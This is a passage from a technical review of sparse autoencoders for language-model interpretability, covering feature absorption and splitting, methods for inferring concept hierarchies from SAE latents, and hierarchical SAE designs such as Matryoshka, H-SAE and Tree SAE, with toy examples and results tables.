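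4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step keeps harmless splitting from being counted. In one SAE, for example, separate latents for capital L and lowercase l both became main latents for the letter.

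Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma and others trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. When more latents could be active, the latents for first letters missed fewer words but also activated on more words that started with other letters. The best latents' average performance never matched the probe's.

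These rates are probably underestimates, because the metric doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the main latent is still weakly active. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer.

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a version that avoids the second problem. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this version measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of estimating its effect on the output. It works at every layer but no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latent.

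First letters are an unusual hierarchy because spelling has little to do with meaning. The same paper on compressed models gives a more typical example, in which an SAE learns one latent for India and another for "Asia except India". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

It is harder to say how much absorption differs between SAE designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that most of SAEBench's general quality scores couldn't reliably rank similar SAEs. The audit didn't test the absorption score, so it's unclear whether small differences in that score are reliable.

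Artificial data avoids some of this uncertainty because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 directions and arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a child could be active only if its parent was. None of the five SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was a direction. The design with the most accurate latents reconstructed the activations poorly, while another improved its reconstruction by using the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right concepts, as the two elephant dictionaries also show.

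### No single set of units

If SAEs were discovering a model's basic concepts, larger dictionaries should eventually converge on one list. Leask and colleagues tested this using eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

They first moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated something already there, and worked only as replacements for similar latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

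The researchers then tested whether the latents of a large dictionary could be broken down further. They trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

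These parts are meaningful. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of a similar size, so general concepts from small dictionaries can survive as parts of specific latents in large ones. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may not fully capture a latent such as "Einstein".

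Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic concepts, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. On this view, some splitting reflects how much detail the task needs. For example, a researcher studying capitalisation needs separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L, but a single latent is enough for studying spelling. This is a good defence of splits whose parts have clear meanings and together cover the original concept. It doesn't cover a latent for "starts with S, except for 'short'", because nobody would choose that category for any task.

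### Whether the general concepts come back

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue more optimistically that a model does have a unique set of basic features, and that SAEs mix these features up when they have too few latents or too strict a limit on how many can be active.

Their example is a "pet" feature with "dog" and "cat" as children. With one latent, the best solution is mostly "pet" with a little of each child mixed in, which is hedging. With two, the best solution is one latent for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, the SAE can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The theory therefore predicts that a parent can disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further.

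They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The table shows how much of each group the best latent for "starts with a" covered in one of the models.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

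The largest dictionary also had separate latents for the four groups, so it had latents for both the parent and its children. Across hierarchies of letters, places and species, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes.

However, the number of active latents also rose, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared, so the limit on active latents seems to matter more here than dictionary size.

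This may also explain why Chanin and colleagues had earlier found absorption in a TopK SAE trained on artificial data. They concluded that absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. But they allowed an average of two active latents per input, while the data had an average of 2.14 active features, so absorbing the parent let another latent be active.

Peng and colleagues and Dorrell reach seemingly contradictory results because they analyze different objectives. An L1 penalty increases with all latent activity, so merging "animal" into "elephant" always lowers the penalty in the example above. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, an optimal L1 dictionary can give every activation its own latent, so splitting need not stop at any natural level. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but has no added penalty for reaching that limit, so merging has no advantage when the limit is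 high enough.

The theorem also assumes that parent and child vary in strength separately. To rebuild a token with "animal" at strength p and "elephant" at strength q, the absorbing dictionary must set its first latent to p − q. If q is larger than p, this is negative, which an SAE doesn't allow. Such tokens increase the absorbing dictionary's loss. The elephant example has none because both strengths are always 1.

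Another of their results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests used to match latents can miss absorption. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match, meaning a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. But the absorbing latent (**a** + **e**)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with the true elephant direction, so it would count as a match. The "animal" latent would too, because its direction doesn't change when it stops activating on elephants. Comparing when latents are active, which gave matches for 60–66%, has the same problem, because the correlation between the complete "animal" latent and the one without elephants is 0.87, above the threshold of 0.7.

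The recovery of the letter groups is better evidence because it directly measures which cases the parent latent covers. But it comes from embedding models, and the researchers have not yet repeated it on activations inside a language model. Researchers also have no established way to know how many features are truly active in a model, so they can't set the limit to the right value.

### What is lost and what is spread out

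In the elephant example, the absorbing dictionary still contains all the information about which tokens involve animals, because a token is about an animal exactly when either latent is active. The reconstruction is perfect, so a probe for "animal" would work as well on x̂ as on x. The animal direction is also still present, as half of the elephant latent.

Absorption makes it harder to find evidence that elephants are animals. In the faithful dictionary, "animal" is active on every elephant token and "elephant" is active on a fifth of animal tokens, so co-activation identifies "animal" as the parent. In the absorbing dictionary, the two latents are never active together, so co-activation would suggest that they exclude each other, as "cat" and "dog" might.

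Splitting creates a similar difficulty. Someone already looking for the category "punctuation" can rebuild it by combining the latents for commas, full stops and question marks. But a flat list doesn't show which groups of latents the model treats as categories, and 20 latents can form over a million groups of two or more.

The activations in the elephant example fit two descriptions equally well. The model could have a general "animal" feature with "elephant" sometimes added, or two separate categories whose directions are 45 degrees apart. Telling these apart would take tokens where the two strengths vary separately, or an intervention that shows how later layers use the shared part. Chanin and colleagues had evidence from an intervention for "short", where Gemma's answer depended on the part of latent 1085 that lay along the general "starts with S" direction.

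Hedging can lose information. When the only relevant latent is the mixed 0.97**a** + 0.23**e**, a weakly represented elephant can activate it as strongly as a strongly represented cat, and no other latent distinguishes the two. A small dictionary also misses some concepts entirely, such as "make sure" in GPT-2. Their traces remain only in the reconstruction error, which an inventory leaves out.

Absorption would hide the two models' disagreement about whales from anyone who looked only at when latents are active. Suppose each model's "whale" latent has absorbed its parent, which is "mammal" in Model A and "fish" in Model B. Neither "mammal" nor "fish" would then be active on whales in either model, and the activation records could be identical. But the "whale" latent's direction would still point partly towards "mammal" in Model A and partly towards "fish" in Model B.

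## Drawing a hierarchy from a finished dictionary

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have flat dictionaries, so researchers have to infer any hierarchy after training. They have built graphs, clusters and maps from the latents' activation records, directions and descriptions, but a link means something different in each.

### From counts to arrows

The most common method uses co-activation to look for implication, as when "mammal" is active nearly every time "whale" is. Suppose that, out of 100,000 tokens, the "animal" latent is active on 10,000, "mammal" on 4,000 and "whale" on 200.

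| Possible parent | Possible child | Tokens with both | Tokens with the child | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | mammal | 3,800 | 4,000 | 0.95 |
| mammal | whale | 190 | 200 | 0.95 |
| animal | whale | 196 | 200 | 0.98 |
| mammal | animal | 3,800 | 10,000 | 0.38 |
| whale | mammal | 190 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| whale | animal | 196 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

Grandien and colleagues turn such shares into a graph in four steps, using SAEs for image models and 500,000 images:

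1. Drop latents that are active on fewer than 20 images, because their shares are unreliable.
2. Draw an arrow from parent to child wherever the share is at least 0.9.
3. Remove top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, along with anything that hangs only from them. Also remove any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary.
4. Remove every arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

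In the example, the second step draws the arrows in the first three rows. The fourth step removes the one from "animal" to "whale", because a path already runs through "mammal". This leaves the chain animal → mammal → whale. (The third step would delete such a small graph, so "animal" would need at least three more descendants.)

Grandien and colleagues take their formula for the share from *CFM*, which weights each case by the child's strength:

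share = (child's total strength where both are active) / (child's total strength everywhere).

If "whale" has a strength of 1 on the 190 tokens it shares with "mammal" and 0.2 on the other 10, the share rises from 0.95 to 190/192, or 0.99. Weak activations of the child therefore have little effect on the share. The formula doesn't use the parent's strength.

The graph for an ordinary TopK SAE contained about 2,120 of its 6,144 latents, nearly all on two levels. Graphs from another SAE in the study sensibly placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. But they also placed angels under birds, probably because angels have wings. A latent for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as children. The image model had learned from captions, where the same word can describe all three.

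### What the threshold can get wrong

A threshold alone can leave loops in the graph. If two latents are nearly always active together, each passes the test as the other's parent. One remedy is to keep only the arrow from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.

A chain of arrows can also mislead, even when each arrow passes the test. Suppose "flying" is active on 90% of "bird" tokens, and "bird" is active on every "penguin" token. The method draws flying → bird → penguin, which puts penguins under flying things even if "flying" and "penguin" are never active together.

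Absorption changes the shape of the graph. If the "whale" latent has absorbed "mammal", so that "mammal" is active on only 20 of the 200 whale tokens, the share falls to 0.10 and the arrow from "mammal" to "whale" disappears. The arrow from "animal" to "whale" is then no longer redundant, so it stays, and the graph places "whale" under "animal" but not under "mammal".

The results also depend on what counts as being active together. *CFM* counts concepts as active together only when they occur in the same small patch of an image, because counting over whole images could make "field" a parent of "cow". The equivalent for text is to count concepts that are active on the same token rather than anywhere in the same passage. Even within a patch, the arrows don't distinguish kinds from parts, so "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can both be children of "turtle".

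### Masked cosine similarity

*Masked cosine similarity* compares the strengths of two latents only on tokens where the possible child is active. It treats the two lists of strengths as vectors and takes the cosine between them.

Replacing every strength with 1 for active and 0 for inactive gives the square root of the unweighted share, which for "mammal" and "whale" is √0.95, or 0.97. This version ranks pairs in the same order as the share, so it adds no new evidence. Cao and Thai compared four versions and found that this one identified the most convincing pairs.

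When the measure uses the actual strengths, one token can dominate the score. For example, if the child has a strength of 10 on one token and 1 on seven others, and the parent is active only on the first, the unweighted share is 1/8 but the masked cosine is 0.97. The cosine also doesn't depend on the parent's overall strength, so halving all of the parent's strengths leaves it unchanged. Some versions correct for this by scaling the score by the latents' maximum strengths.

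Whether a hierarchy appears can depend on the measure used. Grandien and colleagues tested an SAE that picks latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones left over. Its related latents are seldom active together, so co-activation gave an empty graph for one image model. Masked cosine similarity gave a graph of about 500 latents, but the "parents" were nearly always more specific than their "children".

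### Everyone's parent, and a child about politics

Cao and Thai call the unweighted share *activation coverage* and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient for a hierarchy. Their evidence comes from SAEs for GPT-2 small.

One latent was active on 20% of tokens. Its direction lay close to the axis along which the model's activations vary most, and the researchers found no clear meaning in the tokens that activated it. But most of the rarer latents with clear meanings were active only when it was, so the test made it their parent.

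Dividing each share by the parent's overall frequency would not solve this. In the example above, "mammal" is active on 4% of all tokens and 95% of whale tokens, about 24 times its usual rate. A latent active on 20% of tokens can reach at most five times its usual rate, whether it is meaningless or represents a very general concept. Grandien and colleagues' limit on the number of children has the same weakness, because it would also remove a genuine concept with hundreds of subtypes.

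In the second example, the parent is a latent for time, which was active on words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Two of the children that coverage assigned to it were more specific time latents, including one for Monday. A third was active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only faintly active on those words, but the test counts any activation above zero. Weighting by the strength of the child's activation would not help, because the weak activation is the parent's.

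Both examples come from Cao and Thai's Tree SAE, which silences a child whenever its assigned parent is inactive, so training may have produced some of the perfect scores. But Cao and Thai also found an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98 in an SAE without this rule. Coverage is still informative, because pairs with higher coverage in ordinary TopK SAEs were more likely to pass a second test of shared meaning.

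### The reconstruction condition

The second test asks whether the parent's direction helps to rebuild the child's concept. Cao and Thai define the score as

S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p),

where d_p and d_c are the directions of the parent and child latents and d* is the true direction of the child's concept. All three have length 1. Because the score takes the smaller of the two dot products, both latents must point partly towards the concept. "Time" fails as a parent of the political latent because its direction contributes almost nothing to "Republican".

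Because d* is unknown, the researchers estimate it using the weights of a linear probe trained to separate tokens where the child latent is active from all other tokens. In their main comparison, a pair passes if both of its latents are among the five in the dictionary closest to the estimated direction.

The elephant example from the discussion of absorption shows how much the score depends on this estimate. In that example, other animals have activation **a**, elephants have **a** + **e**, and the remaining tokens have zero. If d* is the difference between the average elephant token and the average of all other tokens, it has a cosine of 0.62 with the "animal" direction, so the true parent scores well. But a probe can separate elephants perfectly by using **e** alone, in which case its cosine with "animal" would be 0 and the true parent would score poorly. A real probe's cosine probably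 falls between these two values, so a low score may reflect how the researcher trained the probe.

The first estimate gives "animal" a score of 0.62 in both the faithful dictionary and the absorbing one, because "animal" has the same direction in both. The reconstruction score could therefore suggest a link that no longer shows up in coverage, such as the one that separates Models A and B.

Used alone, however, it also finds false parents. The probe for the "Monday" latent was closer to a latent for numerical prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. Cao and Thai therefore require both conditions, so a pair hidden by absorption still fails because its coverage is too low.

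### Clusters and families

Clustering puts latents into groups without saying which is the parent. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered about 16,000 latents from Gemma 2 2B in two ways. One used the cosines between the latents' directions. The other counted how often two latents were active within the same block of 256 tokens, and converted the counts to a *phi coefficient*, the correlation between two yes-or-no records:

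φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁·n₀·n·₁n·₀).

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both latents, n₀₀ is the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers with only one. The terms under the square root are the total numbers of blocks with and without each latent.

For the "whale" and "mammal" token counts, φ is only 0.21, even though "mammal" is active on 95% of whale tokens, because most mammal tokens are not about whales. φ is also the same in both directions. A measure like this favours latents with similar frequencies, such as near-synonyms, over a rare child and its common parent.

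With two clusters, one contained latents for code and mathematics, and the other contained latents for ordinary English. Adding a third cluster split the English group into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. These groups are types of document, so latents for whales and enzymes might both belong to the scientific group even though neither is a kind of the other.

The clusters based on co-occurrence matched those based on direction 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. This rules out chance, but a large sample can make even a modest match highly significant. The result also supports only the claim that latents active in similar documents point in similar directions.

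O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, add a direction to the links. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 425,000 abstracts in astrophysics and machine learning, with one vector per abstract. To find what they call *feature families*, they:

1. kept only latents whose descriptions predicted their activations well;
2. linked two latents if they overlapped on at least 10% of the abstracts that activated one of them;
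3. kept the strongest set of links that contained no loops, known as a *maximum spanning tree*;
4. pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one;
5. removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller, overlapping families.

The 10% threshold is far too low to show that one concept implies another, so an arrow shows only that two concepts are related and that one is more common. The ban on loops can also remove links from concepts with several parents. If "mammal" and "sea animal" both fall under "animal", and "whale" falls under both "mammal" and "sea animal", the four links form a loop and the tree must drop one of them. Repeating the process may recover some of the dropped links.

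Children overlapped with their parent about 11 times as much as with each other in the smallest astrophysics SAE, but only 1.2 times as much in the largest machine-learning SAE. Even a high ratio is partly a result of the method, because it chooses the most frequent latent as the parent, and a frequent latent overlaps more with everything.

### Maps of descriptions

Marcílio-Jr and Eler build their map of descriptions, Concept Explorer, by turning each description into a vector with a text-embedding model and connecting latents whose descriptions are similar. The software then simulates random walks along these connections and keeps the latents that the walks visit most often as *landmarks* for the next level up. A user can select a landmark to see the group of latents it represents. One landmark represented 20 latents for programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators.

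A landmark is well connected, but it isn't necessarily more general than the latents below it. The map would also put an "animal" latent near "elephant" even if the "animal" latent had stopped activating on elephants, because its description would probably still be "animals". The map helps people find latents in a large inventory, but its links don't show how the original model relates its concepts.

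### Links across tokens and layers

Some links are about what comes next. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the strengths z of all latents at token t as

z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + … + B₂₀z_{t−20} + Mz_t + noise.

The B matrices hold *time-delayed* relations, from latents at earlier tokens to latents at the current one. M holds *instantaneous* relations between latents at the same token. In a small Pythia model, the delayed relations included links from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal text and from nationalities, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that follow them. The instantaneous relations included a link from months to full dates, which is closer to a part-whole relation than to a subtype because a month is part of a date. The researchers call the relations causal but inferred them from recorded activations,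 without intervening on the model.

Song and colleagues learn the relations and the dictionary together, so their method doesn't work on a finished SAE. For comparison, they fitted a regression to the latents of an ordinary SAE. They scored each method by how far its strongest relation in structured text stood out from the spread of all its coefficients. On legal text, the joint method scored 19.95 and the regression 0.54. Part of this gap may come from the joint method's training, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so makes the remaining ones stand out.

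*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) connects latents across layers instead. It combines a co-occurrence graph with a second graph based on a *transcoder*, a sparse network used in place of the model's computation between two layers. An arrow in the second graph means a concept at the earlier layer appears to support one at the later layer. If "whale" supported "mammal", the arrow would run from child to parent, opposite to the arrows in a hierarchy.

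### Which links count as "is a kind of"

The table shows what each type of evidence supports and gives an invented example of a non-subtype link it might produce for "whale".

| Evidence | Link it supports | Shows which concept is broader? | Misleading link for "whale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent is active whenever the other is | Implication | Usually | sea |
| Similar directions | Similarity | No | dolphin |
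| Active in the same passages | Topic | No | harbour |
| Similar descriptions | Similar wording | No | whaling ship |
| Active on earlier tokens | Sequence | No | humpback |
| Transcoder pathway | Support in a computation | No | ocean |

Of these, a subtype relation requires only implication. If a model treats whales as mammals and the latents match the concepts, "mammal" must be active whenever "whale" is. But an implication doesn't establish a subtype relation, as "turtle shell" shows. Because of absorption, a missing implication is only weak evidence against a subtype relation.

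## Training dictionaries that contain a hierarchy

Absorption can erase the implication between "whale" and "mammal" while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is still training, and a method that uses only activation records from the finished SAE can't recover it. Several groups have therefore changed how SAEs are trained. Some designs only protect general latents from absorption. Others store a parent for each latent, so the finished dictionary also records how its latents are linked.

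### Prefixes that have to work alone

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a single dictionary whose latents have a fixed order. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct every activation without help from the rest. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors,

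loss = Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The earlier elephant example shows why this discourages absorption. There, elephants have activation **a** + **e** and other animals have activation **a**. Suppose "animal" is in the first group and "elephant" in a later one. If "animal" is inactive on elephants, the first group reconstructs none of their activation and its squared error is |**a** + **e**|² = 2. If "animal" is active, the error is |**e**|² = 1. Absorption therefore raises the error of every prefix that contains the parent without the child.

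With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a flat SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per first letter, while the flat SAE needed three. It explained 70% of the variance, slightly less than the flat SAE's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Its latents also had less in common with one another. In a separate comparison with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the flat ones.

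Bussmann and colleagues showed this difference in a small model trained on children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female words that still activated on "Lily".

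The protection applies only between groups. Two latents among the first 2,048 are always available together, so one can absorb the other as easily as before. Using ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made Gemma's predictions from the reconstructed activations clearly worse.

The first group is itself a small dictionary, so it hedges too. If it had only one latent in the elephant example, its best direction would be about 0.97**a** + 0.23**e**. Minimising its error and the full dictionary's error together gives about 0.99**a** + 0.12**e** (ignoring any sparsity penalty), which roughly halves the contamination from **e** but doesn't remove it. This improvement depends on the later group's errors adjusting the earlier latent, and it disappears if training blocks those adjustments. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* says that blocking them probably makes hedging worse.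 When Bussmann and colleagues tried blocking them, absorption improved in the sparsest SAEs, but several other scores fell.

The order of the latents is not a hierarchy either. Latents enter the first group by reducing the error on many tokens, which favours frequent concepts over general ones. "Monday" could therefore come before "monotreme", even though "monotreme" has subtypes and "Monday" has hardly any. The dictionary also stores no links between latents, so an analyst who wants the children of "animal" still has to infer them from co-activation or direction.

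*Group-sparsity penalties* instead change how training penalises active latents. In the simplest version, the penalty for each group of latents is the length of its vector of strengths. If "animal" and "elephant" share a group, the penalty on an elephant token is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 in the faithful dictionary and √(0² + 1.41²) = 1.41 in the absorbing one. Absorption no longer lowers the penalty, but it doesn't raise it either, and someone has to choose the groups. EWG-SAE, a 2025 design, also uses groups to separate coarse latents from fine ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* points out that both EWG-SAE and the Matryoshka SAE leave the dictionary flat.

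### Explaining what earlier latents left over

An ordinary SAE computes all its strengths at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, compute them one at a time with a *matching-pursuit SAE*:

1. Find the latent whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
3. Repeat with the remainder, up to a fixed number of steps.

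After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed. This suits Park and colleagues' layout, in which the step from a parent concept to its child is perpendicular to the parent's direction.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial activations built from 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Flat SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept them but pushed the directions of siblings so far apart that their cosines were negative. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too alike. On four image models, it also explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents.

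Cao and Thai got much less encouraging results on language. They trained several designs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, but it had more absorption and splitting than a flat TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret.

The selection rule may be part of the reason. On an elephant token, the activation's dot product is 1 with the "animal" direction and 1.41 with the absorbing direction (**a** + **e**)/√2. If the dictionary contains the absorbing direction, the SAE selects it first, and nothing is left to reconstruct with "animal". The loss doesn't penalize that direction. This could also be why Grandien and colleagues found that the "parents" in such an SAE were usually more specific than their "children".

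### A small dictionary under each latent

The *H-SAE*, which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues introduced in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, builds Park and colleagues' layout into the network. It has an ordinary SAE at the top level, with a small expert SAE under each of its latents. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼsⱼ(Vⱼx)],

where the sum runs over the 32 active top-level latents. The term zⱼdⱼ stands for a general concept such as "dog". Vⱼ maps the activation into a space of only four or eight dimensions, where the expert sⱼ picks one *sublatent*, such as "corgi". Uⱼ maps the result back. The sublatent represents what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, and the expert runs only when its parent is active. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.1, makes the top level reconstruct the activation alone, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

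Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. One H-SAE, with about 16,000 top-level latents and 16 sublatents under each, had an "airports" latent with sublatents for American airports and for airport size. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than flat SAEs with the same number of top-level latents and had less absorption. With 64 sublatents under each top-level latent, an H-SAE matched a larger flat SAE using a quarter of the compute.

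The H-SAE also duplicated fewer concepts across languages. The researchers compared the eight strongest latents at the end of a text with the eight strongest for its translation. On a scale from 0 (the same latents) to 16 (none in common), the difference between English and French was 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the flat SAE.

The reconstruction comparison gives the hierarchical SAE an advantage, because it can have up to 32 active sublatents in addition to its 32 active parents. A stricter comparison would give the flat SAE the same total number of active entries.

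Each active expert must also activate a sublatent, even when none fits. In one H-SAE trained on Gemma's output vocabulary, the word "Queen" activated a "king" latent with a strength of 0.53 and a sublatent for crowns at −0.0009. An analyst would have to ignore such weak links. Some of the stronger links also express relations other than subtype. "Stanford" sits under "Bay Area", which is a relation of part to whole, and "divorce" sits under "marriage".

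### Parents in a coarser dictionary

In a *feature forest*, parents and children are in different dictionaries. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, trained four SAEs together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent in one SAE can have a single parent in the next smaller one. The method uses feature splitting, so if "time" splits into several latents in a larger dictionary, those become its children.

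Each SAE has its own reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. A further term compares every parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions:

|f_p(x) − Σ f_c(x)|²,

where f(x) here means a latent's strength multiplied by its direction. In addition, training occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with its children's, so the two have to be roughly interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, each latent moves to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent.

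Parents and children can't be fully interchangeable. Suppose "animal" contributes **a** on an elephant token and its child "elephant" contributes **a** + **e**. The extra term is then |**e**|² = 1, and the only way to reduce it to zero is to drop **e**, the part specific to elephants. Luo and colleagues give the term a weight of just 0.01. Higher weights improved the match between levels but eventually harmed reconstruction.

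For comparison, they trained four SAEs separately and assigned parents afterward by the same similarity rule.

| Measure | Feature forest | Parents assigned afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, largest SAE | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Absorption, largest SAE | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Parent active when the child is | 77% | 66% |
| Child active when the parent is | 43% | 34% |

A language model that judged 5,000 pairs also classified more of the forest's links as hierarchical. One tree split a general "time" latent into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch then split into latents for "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day.

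Even so, a child was active without its parent in almost a quarter of cases, which should never happen with true subtypes. On layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, the parent was active in only 35% of cases, compared with 31% for the separately trained SAEs. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mismatches come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

### A tree with a gate

Cao and Thai's *Tree SAE* makes that kind of mismatch impossible. It stores the whole tree in one dictionary, with several levels of latents, and silences a child whenever its parent is inactive:

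f*_c(x) = f_c(x) if f*_p(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Latents without a parent are treated as children of an imaginary root that is always active. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first level has to reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two levels have to reconstruct it together, and so on.

The gate alone could still join unrelated concepts, so Cao and Thai analysed how the loss affects a parent's direction. Suppose a parent direction **p** and a child direction **c** are at right angles and together can reconstruct the child's concept **d** perfectly. An ordinary loss is then 0 however little the parent contributes. The loss over several levels adds the parent's own error, 1 − (**p** · **d**)². This error is 1 for an unrelated parent and 0.5 for one at 45 degrees to the concept, so training moves the parent towards the child's concept. With a single child, the loss would be lowest if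 the parent matched the concept exactly, but a parent of many children can't match them all. The loss therefore makes unrelated pairs less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, the "time" latent has a political child.

A gate also means that a child gets little training if its parent is rarely active. Cao and Thai periodically reassign unused children, giving each one to the parent with the largest training loss per child, counting the new child. A parent's loss is the total over the tokens where it is active. For example, if two parents with no children yet have losses of 12 and 5, four children would go to the first parent (12 per child), the first again (6), the second (5) and the first again (4).

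In a four-level test, this left almost no latents unused, compared with 8% of the latents at one level without it. That test also applied an extra loss term at every level to revive unused latents. In the main experiments, Cao and Thai applied the term only to the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents unused. They list the high number of unused latents as a limitation of the design.

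On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding absorption and splitting, and slightly worse at avoiding composition. They reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and flat TopK SAEs. With 6,144 latents, they also beat Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. Child latents of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they had mostly learned different features.

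Cao and Thai sampled 100 frequently active parents from each SAE and counted how many parent-child pairs met both activation coverage and their reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. The links stored in Tree SAEs did slightly better than links inferred from the same dictionaries by masked cosine similarity. Since the gate guarantees perfect coverage for the stored links, only the reconstruction condition tests them.

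### The reported results side by side

Values in parentheses are for comparison SAEs without hierarchical training. Cells without a number give the direction of the difference from a flat SAE. The matching-pursuit results are from Cao and Thai.

| Design | Model and layer | Latents | Variance explained | Absorption | Splitting | Parent-child links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 70% (72%) | 0.05 (0.49) | 1 latent per letter (3) | None stored |
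| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | 24,576 | Higher | Higher | More | None stored |
| H-SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | About 16,000, with 16 sublatents each | Higher | Lower | – | Stored; shown by examples |
| Feature forest | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2,048 to 16,384 in four SAEs | 71.0% (71.2%) | 0.08 (0.16) | Becomes the tree | Parent active for 77% of child activity (66%) |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | 24,576 | Higher | Lower | Less | Stored; more pairs meet both conditions |

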